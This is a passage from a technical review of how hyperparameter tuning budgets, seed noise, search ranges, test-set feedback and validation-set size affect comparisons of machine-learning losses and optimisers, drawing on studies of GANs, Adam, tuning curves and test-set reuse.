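In the example with a standard deviation of 2 points, the variance is 4. Suppose that 3 comes from the settings and 1 from the seeds. If both are normally distributed, three quarters of the winner's lead over the mean comes from its settings. On retraining, the winner of 50 trials falls from 64.5 to an average of 63.4, and the winner of 5 trials falls from 62.3 to 61.7. The gap between the losses shrinks from 2.2 to 1.6 points. The remaining gap is repeatable, but it still reflects the tuning and not the loss, because the other loss could have gained those 1.6 points with 45 more trials.

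Lourie and colleagues measured seed noise for a ResNet18 on ImageNet. They took eight settings from a random search, spaced evenly from poor to best, and trained each 128 times. From the 37.5th percentile of settings upwards, the standard deviation of the error rate stayed at about 0.12 percentage points. Reporting the best of 50 runs of one such setting would lower the error rate by about 0.27 points through luck alone.

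In a much larger study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used recorded data to train policies, which are programs that choose actions in simulated robots and games. In 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more across hyperparameter settings than across seeds. Among the top quarter of settings, the two kinds of variation were about equal. More trials therefore mostly lead to better settings at first, but the choice among the last few good candidates depends heavily on luck.

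### Seven GAN losses with 100 trials each

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) gave researchers an early large test of how tuning affects the comparison of losses. A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell these images from real ones. Let D(x) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image x is real. The original paper of 2014 proposed one loss for the discriminator and two alternatives for the generator, each averaged over images:

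discriminator: L = −ln D(real) − ln(1 − D(generated))

generator, minimax: L = ln(1 − D(generated))

generator, non-saturating: L = −ln D(generated)

Both generator losses fall as D, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a generated image is real, rises. They differ most early in training, when the generator is poor. At D = 0.01, the non-saturating loss changes about 100 times as fast with D as the minimax loss, so it gives the generator a much stronger gradient.

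*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared these two losses with five later ones. WGAN lets the discriminator output any number instead of a probability and clips its weights to keep it smooth. WGAN GP replaces the clipping with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, and DRAGAN adds such a penalty to the original discriminator loss. LSGAN uses squared errors. BEGAN uses a discriminator that reconstructs its input, and compares the reconstruction errors for real and generated images.

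They scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). The evaluator passes real and generated images through an Inception network pretrained on ImageNet and takes the vectors from one of its layers. The mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of each set of vectors then enter this formula, with r for real and g for generated:

FID = ‖μ(r) − μ(g)‖² + Tr(Σ(r) + Σ(g) − 2(Σ(r)Σ(g))^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For one-dimensional vectors, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. For example, means of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 2 give an FID of 2.

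A lower FID is better. Even two sets of real images have a nonzero FID, because they are finite samples. On CIFAR-10, the FID between the training and test images was 5.2. FID rises sharply when a generator leaves out whole classes, but it cannot detect copying, so a generator that had memorised the training images would score almost perfectly.

Every GAN used the same architecture except BEGAN, which needed a different discriminator of similar size. All of them trained with the Adam optimiser on batches of 64 images. For each loss and dataset, Lucic and colleagues drew 100 random settings from wide ranges. The learning rate, for example, ran from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² on a logarithmic scale. They computed the FID every five epochs and kept the best value from each run.

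To see how the result depends on the tuning budget, they used bootstrap resampling. For each budget k, they drew k of the 100 results at random with replacement, kept the lowest FID, and repeated this 5,000 times. With small budgets, the losses reached similar FIDs, and the differences were too noisy for a significant comparison. A weaker loss with a large budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget.

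They then retrained the best setting of each loss 50 times with new seeds. The table gives the mean FID and standard deviation, excluding outlier runs, most of which had collapsed.

| Loss | Settings searched | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 4 | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating | 4 | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
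| LSGAN | 4 | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 5 | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN GP | 5 | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
| DRAGAN | 5 | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 6 | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |

The ranking changes with the dataset. WGAN GP is far ahead on CelebA, a set of face photographs, and last on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Lucic and colleagues concluded that most of the models can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and that no loss consistently beats the non-saturating one from 2014. The table only loosely supports the first claim, since FIDs on CelebA range from 30 to 66. (A later section covers GAN losses whose scores still differ after tuning.) WGAN also has a lower mean FID than the non-saturating loss on all four datasets, although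 the 0.1-point difference on MNIST is noise.

The study gives stronger evidence of how much tuning affects a single loss. WGAN scored 154.5 on CIFAR-10 with its recommended settings and 55.2 after the search. That 99-point improvement is larger than the differences among the seven tuned losses, which all scored within 32 points of one another. The recommended settings came from a different architecture, as they usually do when a paper uses someone else's method as a baseline.

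Like the intervals of Musgrave and colleagues, the standard deviations reflect variation between seeds but not between hyperparameter searches, because each result comes from a single search. Lucic and colleagues also chose checkpoints and settings by their FID against test images, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) drew on this study in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)* when they questioned the theory behind WGAN. Its loss is supposed to approximate the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated distributions, but they found that closer approximations gave worse images. They suggest that WGAN GP originally succeeded because of how it regularises the discriminator and because its hyperparameters were well chosen, rather than because of its new loss.

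### Losses that contain the baseline

Many new losses add one hyperparameter to an old loss and reduce to the old loss at some value of that hyperparameter. CosFace with a margin of zero is the normalized softmax loss. The focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy −ln p by (1 − p)^g, so g = 0 gives plain cross-entropy. The Π-Model with w = 0 is supervised training.

Write S(λ, m) for the score with ordinary hyperparameters λ and extra hyperparameter m, where m = 0 gives the baseline. Then

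best S(λ, m) over all λ and m ≥ best S(λ, 0) over all λ

This holds whether or not m is useful, because the larger search space includes every setting in the smaller one. If a researcher runs the baseline once and counts that run as one of the trials for the new loss, the new loss's best validation score cannot be lower than the baseline's.

Noise can make a new loss look better than the baseline if the researcher tunes only the new loss. Suppose the two losses perform equally well for every value of the new loss's hyperparameter m, the researcher tries ten values, and scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On average, the best of the ten runs will score about 0.5 points above a single baseline run. In a fair comparison, the researcher would also run the baseline ten times, varying its own hyperparameters.

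When both losses get the same limited number of trials, the larger search space can instead be a disadvantage. Suppose 10% of λ settings are good, and the new loss also needs m to fall within a fifth of its range. A random trial succeeds 10% of the time for the baseline and 2% of the time for the new loss. With 20 trials, the baseline finds a good setting 88% of the time and the new loss 33% of the time. With 50 trials, the figures are 99.5% and 64%.

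Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, tested the inequality on optimisers, some of which are also special cases of others. Gradient descent is momentum with the momentum parameter set to zero. Adam divides each parameter's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients plus a constant ε. If ε is very large, the divisor is nearly the same for every parameter, and Adam behaves like momentum. Adam should therefore never do worse than momentum, given enough tuning.

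It was unclear whether this matters with a realistic number of trials, since the hyperparameter values that make Adam match momentum could be too hard to find. Choi and colleagues gave every optimiser 10, 50 or 100 trials, depending on the task, and searched over all its hyperparameters. On image classification and language modelling, the more general optimiser never did worse than its special case, within the error bars. Some differences were large. For example, a transformer needed only 60% as many steps to reach a target error with Adam as with momentum.

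Choi and colleagues treat Adam with a fixed ε and Adam with a tuned ε as two different optimisers. The same convention would help with losses. A table would then have separate rows for the triplet loss with a margin of 1, which produced the weak baselines of 2016, and the triplet loss with a tuned margin.

Nesting also provides a check on published comparisons. If a loss scores clearly below one of its special cases, the search was too small or the researcher fixed the extra hyperparameter at a poor value. Musgrave and colleagues' results pass this check, since CosFace matches or beats the normalized softmax on all three datasets. In the class-imbalance study by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, however, the focal loss scored 1.7 points below plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-10. This gap shows that the exponent did not suit the recipe, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy is better than a focal loss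 with a well-tuned exponent.

### How the search space can decide the ranking

The number of trials is hard to interpret without knowing the ranges they cover. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam and similar optimisers gave a higher test error than plain gradient descent and momentum on every task in their study. They had tuned the learning rate and its decay, but left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults.

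Choi and colleagues reran the experiment on CIFAR-10 with the original code and got the same result. When they also searched over ε and the momentum parameters, all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. They overturned part of a second published ranking in the same way. Their best values of ε on four tasks spanned ten orders of magnitude. The best result for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet used ε = 9,475, whereas the usual default is 10⁻⁸.

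Giving every method the same ranges would not solve the problem, because hyperparameters with the same name can need different values. Nesterov's method, a variant of momentum, tolerates higher values of the momentum parameter than ordinary momentum does. In the 2020 re-run, the best temperature for the NT-Xent loss differed about a hundredfold between Cars196 and SOP, so a range that looked reasonable for one dataset could miss the best value for the other.

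Choi and colleagues chose a separate range for each optimiser after a preliminary search and checked that the best values did not lie at the edge. This procedure takes judgement, and ranges that suit one dataset can fail on another. Lucic and colleagues narrowed their ranges using their Fashion-MNIST results and repeated the search with 50 trials. On the other datasets, the narrow ranges worked well for the non-saturating loss but less well for WGAN, so a paper that used only these ranges would have favoured the non-saturating loss, which is older.

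*Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It* (Cooper, Lu and colleagues, 2021) repeated the Adam experiment with a VGG16 network and also reached opposite conclusions from two search spaces. Confidence intervals did not help, because they measure the variation within one search, not the effect of searching a different range.

A stricter way to draw conclusions is to run K × R random trials, divide them into R groups of K, and accept a conclusion only if every group supports it. This provably prevents contradictory conclusions if the permitted search distributions are similar enough and R is large enough, but it does not guarantee that the conclusion is true.

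Their experiment used a looser version, with 200 trials per optimiser and 10,000 random subsamples. In 78.8% of the subsamples, gradient descent did not beat Adam. A researcher who requires 75% agreement would conclude that gradient descent is no better than Adam, while one who requires 80% would draw no conclusion.

The ranges in this experiment also affect what the tie means. Cooper and colleagues raised the range for ε until Adam's performance began to drop, and ended with values between 10¹⁰ and 10¹². At these values, Adam is effectively momentum. The tie shows that Adam's search space includes a good optimiser, but it provides no evidence that dividing by gradient size helps. Similarly, if a search over a new loss's margin settles on zero, the new loss will tie with the old one because the two are then identical.

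### Tuning curves

A single best score hides how much tuning it took. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best validation score against the number of trials. The plot, often called a tuning curve, needs no extra training, because the researcher can estimate F from the trials already run. If the B scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the weight of the i-th score in the estimate for n trials is

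(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n

For example, suppose three trials scored 60, 62 and 65. For n = 2 the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so the expected best of two trials is 63.4.

Dodge and colleagues compared logistic regression with a small convolutional network on classifying film-review sentences, running 50 random trials for each. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy below about 10 trials, and the network did above that. Comparisons with 5 and 50 trials per model would therefore have different winners, each correct for its budget. A logistic regression trial took 1.6 seconds and a network trial 39 seconds, so if both models were given equal computing time, the network would need a much larger time budget to catch up.

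The curves can also be used to estimate how many trials a method needs to match its published score. On a dataset of science questions, this number ranged from 2 for a word-overlap baseline to 20 for the model that the dataset's creators had proposed. With many trials, every method scored well above its published result. The published comparison had apparently given the baselines less tuning than the proposed model.

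Few papers contained the information needed for such a check. Dodge and colleagues examined 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the search ranges.

If two methods had different tuning budgets and the one with the smaller budget wins, the result is still informative, because more tuning would only improve that method. If the one with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. Dodge and colleagues add that equal budgets may not be fair either, because years of experience with a popular method have already narrowed its hyperparameter search ranges.

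### Bias and noise in the estimated curve

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average. It assumes each set of n trials is drawn with replacement from the B results, so a set can contain the same trial twice and miss the best one. When B and n are both 50, a set includes the best trial only 64% of the time. Drawing without replacement removes this bias. In the example with 60, 62 and 65, the three possible pairs then have maxima of 62, 65 and 65, which average 64.0, compared with 63.4 above.

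The bias can reverse a comparison. In a simulation based on real document classification results, the averaged estimates from 25 trials ranked a simple network above a recurrent one for budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the recurrent network was truly better. Bootstrap confidence intervals were also too narrow. By n = 20, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Tang and colleagues point out that the intervals of Lucic and colleagues have the same problem.

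In their reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) accepted that their original estimate is biased but showed that the unbiased estimate is noisier. In simulations, the original estimate had the lowest average squared error. They also drew 15 to 30 trials per model from 100 real ones, many thousands of times, and counted how often each estimate picked the model that was worse over all 100. The unbiased estimate did so more often than the biased ones.

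The comparison used the estimates at n = B, where the unbiased estimate is the highest score observed. Comparing two maxima, as most results tables do, was therefore the least reliable of the methods tested. The original estimate also gives weight to lower scores, so one lucky trial affects it less. The choice of estimator matters most when n is close to B. At n = 10 and B = 50, the best trial has a similar weight in both, 20% in the unbiased estimate and 18% in the original.

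Neither estimate can predict the result of running more trials. Lourie and colleagues predict it by fitting the quadratic formula above, with normally distributed seed noise added, to the best scores. They tested this method with 1,024 random trials each for a small Llama language model, a DeBERTaV3 model fine-tuned for a language task, and a ResNet18 on ImageNet. The formula matched the best 44%, 57% and 34% of the trials respectively.

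They then fitted it to only 48 trials from each setting and compared the predicted curve with the curve from all 1,024. Confidence bands from an earlier method gave no useful limit beyond 8 trials, while the new bands stayed informative past 48. The new bands also contained the true curve wherever the older ones did. However, the researcher has to judge by eye where the formula starts to apply, and the search space must contain the best setting. If the range is badly chosen, the extrapolated curve will level off at the wrong score.

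### How many trials a ranking needs

In a study published in September 2026, Omi and colleagues showed how many trials a comparison needs in one field, learning policies from recorded data. The study covers ten algorithms, 114 datasets and 162,864 trained policies, which took nearly a million GPU-hours. The algorithms differ in their losses and often in their networks too, so the study does not compare losses alone. Most pairs of algorithm and dataset had 200 trials, so the researchers could check what a smaller search would have found.

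Agreement between rankings was measured with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of algorithms in the same order and −1 if they reverse every pair. In continuous control, where actions are quantities such as the force on a robot's joint, most of the improvement in score came within 25 to 50 trials. Agreement with the 200-trial ranking rose more slowly. In discrete control, here mostly Atari games, the ranking became fairly stable within 10 to 25 trials while the scores continued to improve.

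The ranking in continuous control probably settles slowly because the strongest algorithms have similar scores, so even small late improvements can change their order. The ranking may therefore still change after scores have levelled off. Omi and colleagues recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise, but a narrow lead after 50 trials could still disappear.

Tuning also changed conclusions from earlier papers. On 49 shared datasets, the algorithm BCQ ranked above the algorithm IQL when both ran with their original code and the published settings or the closest available ones, but IQL ranked higher after tuning. Behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, had often come near the bottom of earlier rankings. After tuning, it ranked around the middle in continuous control, and a version that trains only on the best recordings came first on Atari.

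Omi and colleagues checked whether their search ranges were wide enough by counting the trials in which at least one hyperparameter lay within 5% of the edge of its range. If the ranges were too narrow, such trials should be more common among the best 10%. The typical difference was only 0.1 percentage points. The largest was 4.8 points, for CQL, which ranked last in continuous control. Wider ranges might have helped CQL a little, but its original code gave similar results, so a large improvement is unlikely.

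Omi and colleagues ranked the algorithms by averaging the top quarter of each algorithm's settings instead of taking the single best, which reduces the effect of a lucky run. As a check, they trained a 95th-percentile setting for each algorithm and dataset with five seeds. For the continuous-control algorithms, the new ranking agreed closely with the first, with a τ of 0.83 or 0.94 depending on how they combined the scores across datasets.

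They measure agreement against the 200-trial ranking, so agreement must reach 1 at 200 trials. The experiment shows how quickly a smaller search approaches that ranking, but not whether 2,000 trials would change it again.

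## Choosing the model on test data, and how large a validation set must be

The tuning budget determines how many trained models a researcher can choose from. The data used to choose among them also matters. In many papers, researchers choose a model using the same test images on which they later compute the reported score, a practice called test-set feedback.

According to Musgrave and colleagues, metric learning researchers usually measure accuracy on the test classes at regular intervals during training and report the highest value. They also use the test scores to choose margins and learning rates. Some papers instead report the score after a fixed number of iterations, but they do not explain how that number was chosen.

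### The highest of many noisy readings

A test score estimates the accuracy that a model would have on all images of the same kind. If the model's errors on different images are independent, the estimate has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of test images. The usual test half of CUB200 has 5,924 images, so at 60% accuracy the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5,924), or 0.64 points.

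Suppose a training run has levelled off, and ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60%. Their test scores still differ by chance, so the highest is above 60% on average. If the ten scores were independent, the highest would be about 61.0%, according to the formula for the best of k trials.

The scores are not independent, because every checkpoint is tested on the same images. If the test set happens to contain many easy birds, all ten scores rise together, and picking the highest gains nothing from that shared increase. Only the noise that the scores don't share contributes to the expected gain, so if any two scores have correlation ρ, the gain is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent scores. The table gives the gain in points for the CUB200 example.

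| Correlation between scores | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 20 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.45 |

Real networks give an idea of the correlation. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong on the same image. The average was 85%, against 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. For two models with equal accuracy p that agree in this sense on a share η of the images, the correlation is

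ρ = 1 − (1 − η) / (2p(1 − p))

With their average accuracy of 75.6%, this gives about 0.6. Twenty networks from an automated architecture search on CIFAR-10 agreed on 97.5% of images at 96.8% accuracy, which gives about the same value. Neighbouring checkpoints of a single run probably agree more than separately trained networks, so the bottom row of the table may be more accurate for checkpoints.

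Some of the gain from picking a checkpoint is real, because robust error does rise late in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found this rise on four datasets. On ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 4/255, robust error went from 62.7% at the best checkpoint to 85.5% at the end. A validation set is enough to get this part of the gain, as their run with 1,000 held-out images showed. Validation-based stopping has since become the default in that field, according to *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The rest of the gain comes from matching the test images and disappears on new data.

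### Who gains most from test-set feedback

Choosing a model by its test score can change the differences between methods, because the gain depends on how many scores the researcher can choose from and how much they fluctuate. A baseline copied from an older paper may be the score of a single final checkpoint. If the new loss is exactly as good but the researcher reports its best of 20 checkpoints, it leads by 0.75 points when the checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.6. Trying five margins at 20 checkpoints each gives 100 scores to choose from. A loss that trains unstably also gains more than one that trains steadily, because its test-score curve has higher peaks.

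Choosing the model on test data can favor the baseline. *Regularizing cross entropy loss via minimum entropy and K-L divergence* (Ibraheem, 2025) tested two losses that add a term rewarding confident predictions to cross-entropy, using EMNIST-Letters, which has 20,800 test images of handwritten letters. The search for each loss ran for up to 1,000 trials, and the best model was then trained for another 150 epochs. Unusually, the paper reports results for both the final epoch and the best one.

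| Loss | Final epoch (%) | Best epoch (%) | Extra images right at the best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.322 | 95.707 | 80 |
| MIX-ENT | 95.870 | 95.928 | 12 |
| MIN-ENT | 95.865 | 95.933 | 14 |

The new losses lead cross-entropy by about 0.54 points at the final epoch and 0.22 at the best epoch, so reporting the best epoch instead of the final one more than halves the gain. The two new losses also swap places, with one image between them in each case. Ibraheem describes no validation set and uses the best-epoch scores to claim second place on a public leaderboard. MIN-ENT leads the next model on that leaderboard by 0.053 points, or 11 images, while the standard error of a single score is about 29 images.

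*Winning by Peeking* (2026) estimates how much choosing a model on test data could inflate the scores of AutoML tools, which choose and tune models automatically. The search evaluates about 40 candidates within 60 seconds, and the reported score is the highest of their test scores. The median test set has 6,000 rows and the mean accuracy is 74.9%, so one score has a standard error of about 0.56 points. Multiplying each dataset's standard error by √(2 ln 40), or 2.72, predicts an average inflation of 1.30 points.

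The paper treats this figure as an upper bound, since the candidates share the same rows. The multiplier is also high, because the expected maximum of 40 independent normal draws is only about 2.2 standard deviations. But across 382 datasets, the median lead of the tool Orcetra over the better of two rivals was only 0.10 points. Even a fifth of the bound would be more than twice that lead.

*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect on 2,047 datasets. Using the test set to decide when to stop training raised ROC-AUC by 0.8 points on average, and the score rose in 76% of the datasets. Picking the best algorithm on test data added 1.3 points, whether the pool held one algorithm or eleven. The paper's explanation is that the algorithms make highly correlated errors, so extra candidates add almost no new chances of a lucky score. This can explain why the gain does not grow with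 the size of the pool, but not why there is a gain with a single algorithm, where there is nothing to choose. Some other difference between the two procedures probably contributes to the 1.3 points, so the early-stopping result is easier to interpret.

### How many validation images a comparison needs

A researcher who stops using the test set has to choose with validation data, which are noisy too. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe estimate of how many examples this takes. If V is the error rate on n independent validation examples and E is the true error rate, then for any margin t

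P(|V − E| < t) > 1 − 2 exp(−2nt²)

To be 95% sure of being within t, set 2 exp(−2nt²) to 0.05 and solve for n:

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2t²) = 3.69 / (2t²)

For a margin of 1 point, t is 0.01 and n is about 18,400, which Oliver and colleagues round to "nearly 20,000". A margin of half a point requires four times as many examples, about 74,000. If all 50 models in a search must be within 1 point at once, 2/0.05 becomes 100/0.05 and n rises to about 38,000. The amount of data needed therefore grows much more slowly with the number of models than with the precision required.

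Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so it overestimates how many validation examples are needed when the model is good. The standard-error formula gives about 4,300 examples for a classifier with 87% accuracy and 1,800 for one with 95%. Even 4,300 is more than the 4,000 labelled training images in the CIFAR-10 semi-supervised benchmark, and the methods that Oliver and colleagues compared often differ by 1 point or less.

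Standard benchmarks avoid the problem by keeping a large labelled validation set. The one for SVHN has about 7,000 images, seven times as many as the labelled training set. In practice, someone with 8,000 labels would train on most of them. To test validation sets of realistic size, Oliver and colleagues scored models trained with each semi-supervised method on 1,000 labels, using ten random, non-overlapping subsets of the full validation set at each size. They could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation images but not with 100.

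The standard error explains this result. The methods' test errors on SVHN spanned only 2.3 percentage points. At a 6% error rate, a single score has a standard error of 2.4 points on 100 images and 0.75 points on 1,000 images.

These estimates can overstate the noise in a comparison between two models. Choosing between models requires only the difference between their scores, and if both are scored on the same images, much of the noise cancels. Suppose 1,000 validation images include 40 that only model A classifies correctly and 25 that only model B does. A leads by 15 images, or 1.5 percentage points. The images that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the lead, so its standard error depends on the other 65 and is about √65 images, or 0.8 points. If both models misclassify 30 more images, A's error is 5.5% and B's is 7.0%. Scoring them on two separate sets of 1,000 images would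 then give the difference a standard error of 1.1 points.

To be 95% sure of the difference within a margin d, the researcher needs roughly

n = 1.96² × (1 − η) / d²

examples, where η is again the share on which the models are both right or both wrong. For two of the ImageNet classifiers of Mania and colleagues, with η = 0.85, a margin of 1 point takes about 5,800 images. Without any correlation it would take about 14,200.

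Oliver and colleagues repeated the analysis using the difference between each method's error and that of the Π-Model on the same validation images. At realistic validation sizes, this difference still varied more across the ten sets than it did between methods. The formula predicts this if two methods disagree on, say, 6% of the images, since the difference then has a standard error of about 2.4 points on 100 images. Pairing reduces the number of images needed, but 100 are still too few to detect a gap of 1 or 2 points. Cross-validation uses the labels more efficiently but requires several times as much training, and Oliver and colleagues doubt that it would reduce the noise enough.

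### Test sets that survived years of reuse

In theory, reusing a test set can inflate scores by far more than the gains calculated above. If a researcher fixes k models before looking at the test data, the largest error in their scores grows only with √(ln k / n), as Mania and colleagues explain. If each new model depends on earlier test scores, the error can grow with √(k/n). With 100 models and 10,000 test images, these expressions give about 2 and 10 percentage points. In the worst case, a researcher could generate random classifiers, keep those that happen to beat chance on the test set, and combine them by majority vote. The combined classifier would score well on those test images but no better than chance on new ones.

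In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether almost a decade of tuning on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet had overfit models to their original test sets. They built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the same collection procedures as closely as they could. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

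Heavy tuning on the old test images should have left recent models with the largest drops, because they had had the most opportunity to adapt. The opposite happened. On CIFAR-10, the new accuracy followed this line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

A model with 93% accuracy on the old images would get about 84.5% on the new ones, and a model with 95% would get about 87.9%, so a lead of 2 points grows to 3.4. On ImageNet, each point of lead on the old images corresponded to 1.11 points on the new ones. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

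Recht and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to harder images. For ImageNet, crowd workers marked which candidate images showed the intended object. A test set made from the images workers selected most often gave scores 2.1 points higher than the original, while one that matched the original's selection rates gave scores 11.8 points lower. All the images were correctly labelled.

The experiment has two limitations for comparing losses. First, tuning on the test set could have inflated every model's accuracy by a similar amount, which the new ranking would not reveal. Equal inflation would not bias a comparison, but test-set tuning could favour a heavily tuned new loss over a baseline that someone ran once. Second, the ranking was stable across models whose accuracies differ by tens of points, but places changed near the top, where differences were small. The best ImageNet model fell to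 third, and one that had trailed it by 0.4 points rose from fourth to first. Many papers on new losses report gains of about 0.4 points.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, allows a cleaner test of whether repeated use of a test set causes overfitting. It usually splits each test set at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see throughout, and a private part that decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the public and private scores agreed closely, even with up to 35,000 submissions. In some competitions, the top tenth of submissions showed signs of mild overfitting, usually less than 1 percentage point.

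Five accuracy competitions had clearly larger gaps. One was not split randomly into public and private parts. Another had about 4,000 examples recorded from only seven people. The other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, but note that this needs wider study.

Similarity between models helps to explain why so much reuse did so little harm. With 50,000 ImageNet images and an accuracy of 75.6%, an exact calculation that ignores similarity allows 257,397 models, fixed in advance, before the chance that any score is off by more than 1 point reaches 5%. Taking the 85% agreement into account multiplies that number by about four. Mania and colleagues also ran a random search on CIFAR-10 and kept ten checkpoints from each of 320 networks, which also agreed much more than chance would predict. Recht and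 colleagues suggest that reuse may also have done little harm because researchers usually pursue only the models that beat the previous best, so each test score gives them little information about the test images.

Metric-learning benchmarks are less well protected. CUB200 has 5,924 test images, so at 60% accuracy even a single model that nobody has tuned on the test set has a 12% chance of scoring more than 1 point from its true accuracy. Cars196 has about 8,100 test images, which is also below the suggested 10,000, while SOP has about 60,000. The number of classes matters too, for the same reason as the number of people in the Kaggle competition. If accuracy varies between species with a standard deviation of 20 points, a fresh draw of 100 species would move the average by about 2 points, however many photographs each species has. The evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle suggests that a loss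 with a 10-point lead on CUB200 is better, but it offers little support for a 1-point lead that a researcher found by choosing among test scores.

### Validation loss or validation score

A researcher with a large enough validation set still has to decide which validation number should pick the checkpoint. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested this with three training losses. Besides cross-entropy, they used PolyLoss, which adds the term (1 − p) to cross-entropy, with p the probability of the true class. The third was C-Loss, which for a label y of −1 or 1 and a network output o is

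L = 1 − exp(−(y − o)² / (2 × 0.5²))

C-Loss never exceeds 1, however wrong the output is, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

They trained small networks with one hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets, using ten-fold cross-validation for up to 20,000 epochs, and ResNet-50 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For each run, they picked a checkpoint by one of the three losses or by the target score, always measured on validation data. They did this in two ways. One was to look back over all the epochs. The other was early stopping with a patience of 20, which ends training once the validation number has failed to improve for 20 epochs in a row. They then compared the chosen checkpoint with the best one in the whole run:

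gap = (best test score − test score of the chosen checkpoint) / best test score

If the best checkpoint scores 80% and the chosen one 76%, the relative gap is 5%. The table gives the 95th percentile of the gap in accuracy on the two image datasets, so it describes bad cases rather than typical ones.

| Training loss | Epochs considered | Picked by cross-entropy | Picked by PolyLoss | Picked by C-Loss | Picked by accuracy |
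|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | All | 18.3% | 15.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| Cross-entropy | Until early stop | 18.3% | 15.5% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| PolyLoss | All | 20.6% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| PolyLoss | Until early stop | 20.6% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| C-Loss | All | 43.2% | 40.0% | 7.5% | 5.1% |
| C-Loss | Until early stop | 90.4% | 90.4% | 20.5% | 14.0% |

Validation cross-entropy is a poor criterion for choosing the model here, even for networks trained with cross-entropy, probably because a few confident mistakes can dominate the average. Suppose a network misclassifies one image in 20, and during training the probability it gives to the true class of each of these images falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The average cross-entropy rises by 0.23 although accuracy has not changed, so the lowest validation loss may come long before the highest accuracy. C-Loss limits how much each mistake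 can add to the average, which would explain why it is a much better criterion.

A shared selection rule can therefore favour one training loss over another. When every checkpoint is picked by validation cross-entropy, the networks trained with C-Loss lose up to 43% of their best accuracy in these bad cases, against 18% for those trained with cross-entropy. When each network's checkpoint is picked by the loss it was trained with, the C-Loss networks lose less, 7.5% against 18.3%. Picking by validation accuracy over all epochs treats the three losses most evenly. However, the images were not augmented, which encourages overfitting, so the choice of criterion may matter less in a stronger training recipe.

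Early stopping changes the result for the tabular data. With all epochs available, choosing the model by the target score gave the smallest gap in eight of the nine combinations of training loss and score. For cross-entropy training and macro-F1, which averages per-class scores so that rare classes count as much as common ones, this method gave a gap of 17.1%. With early stopping, its gap rose to 43.4%, while choosing by validation cross-entropy gave a gap of 33.5%.

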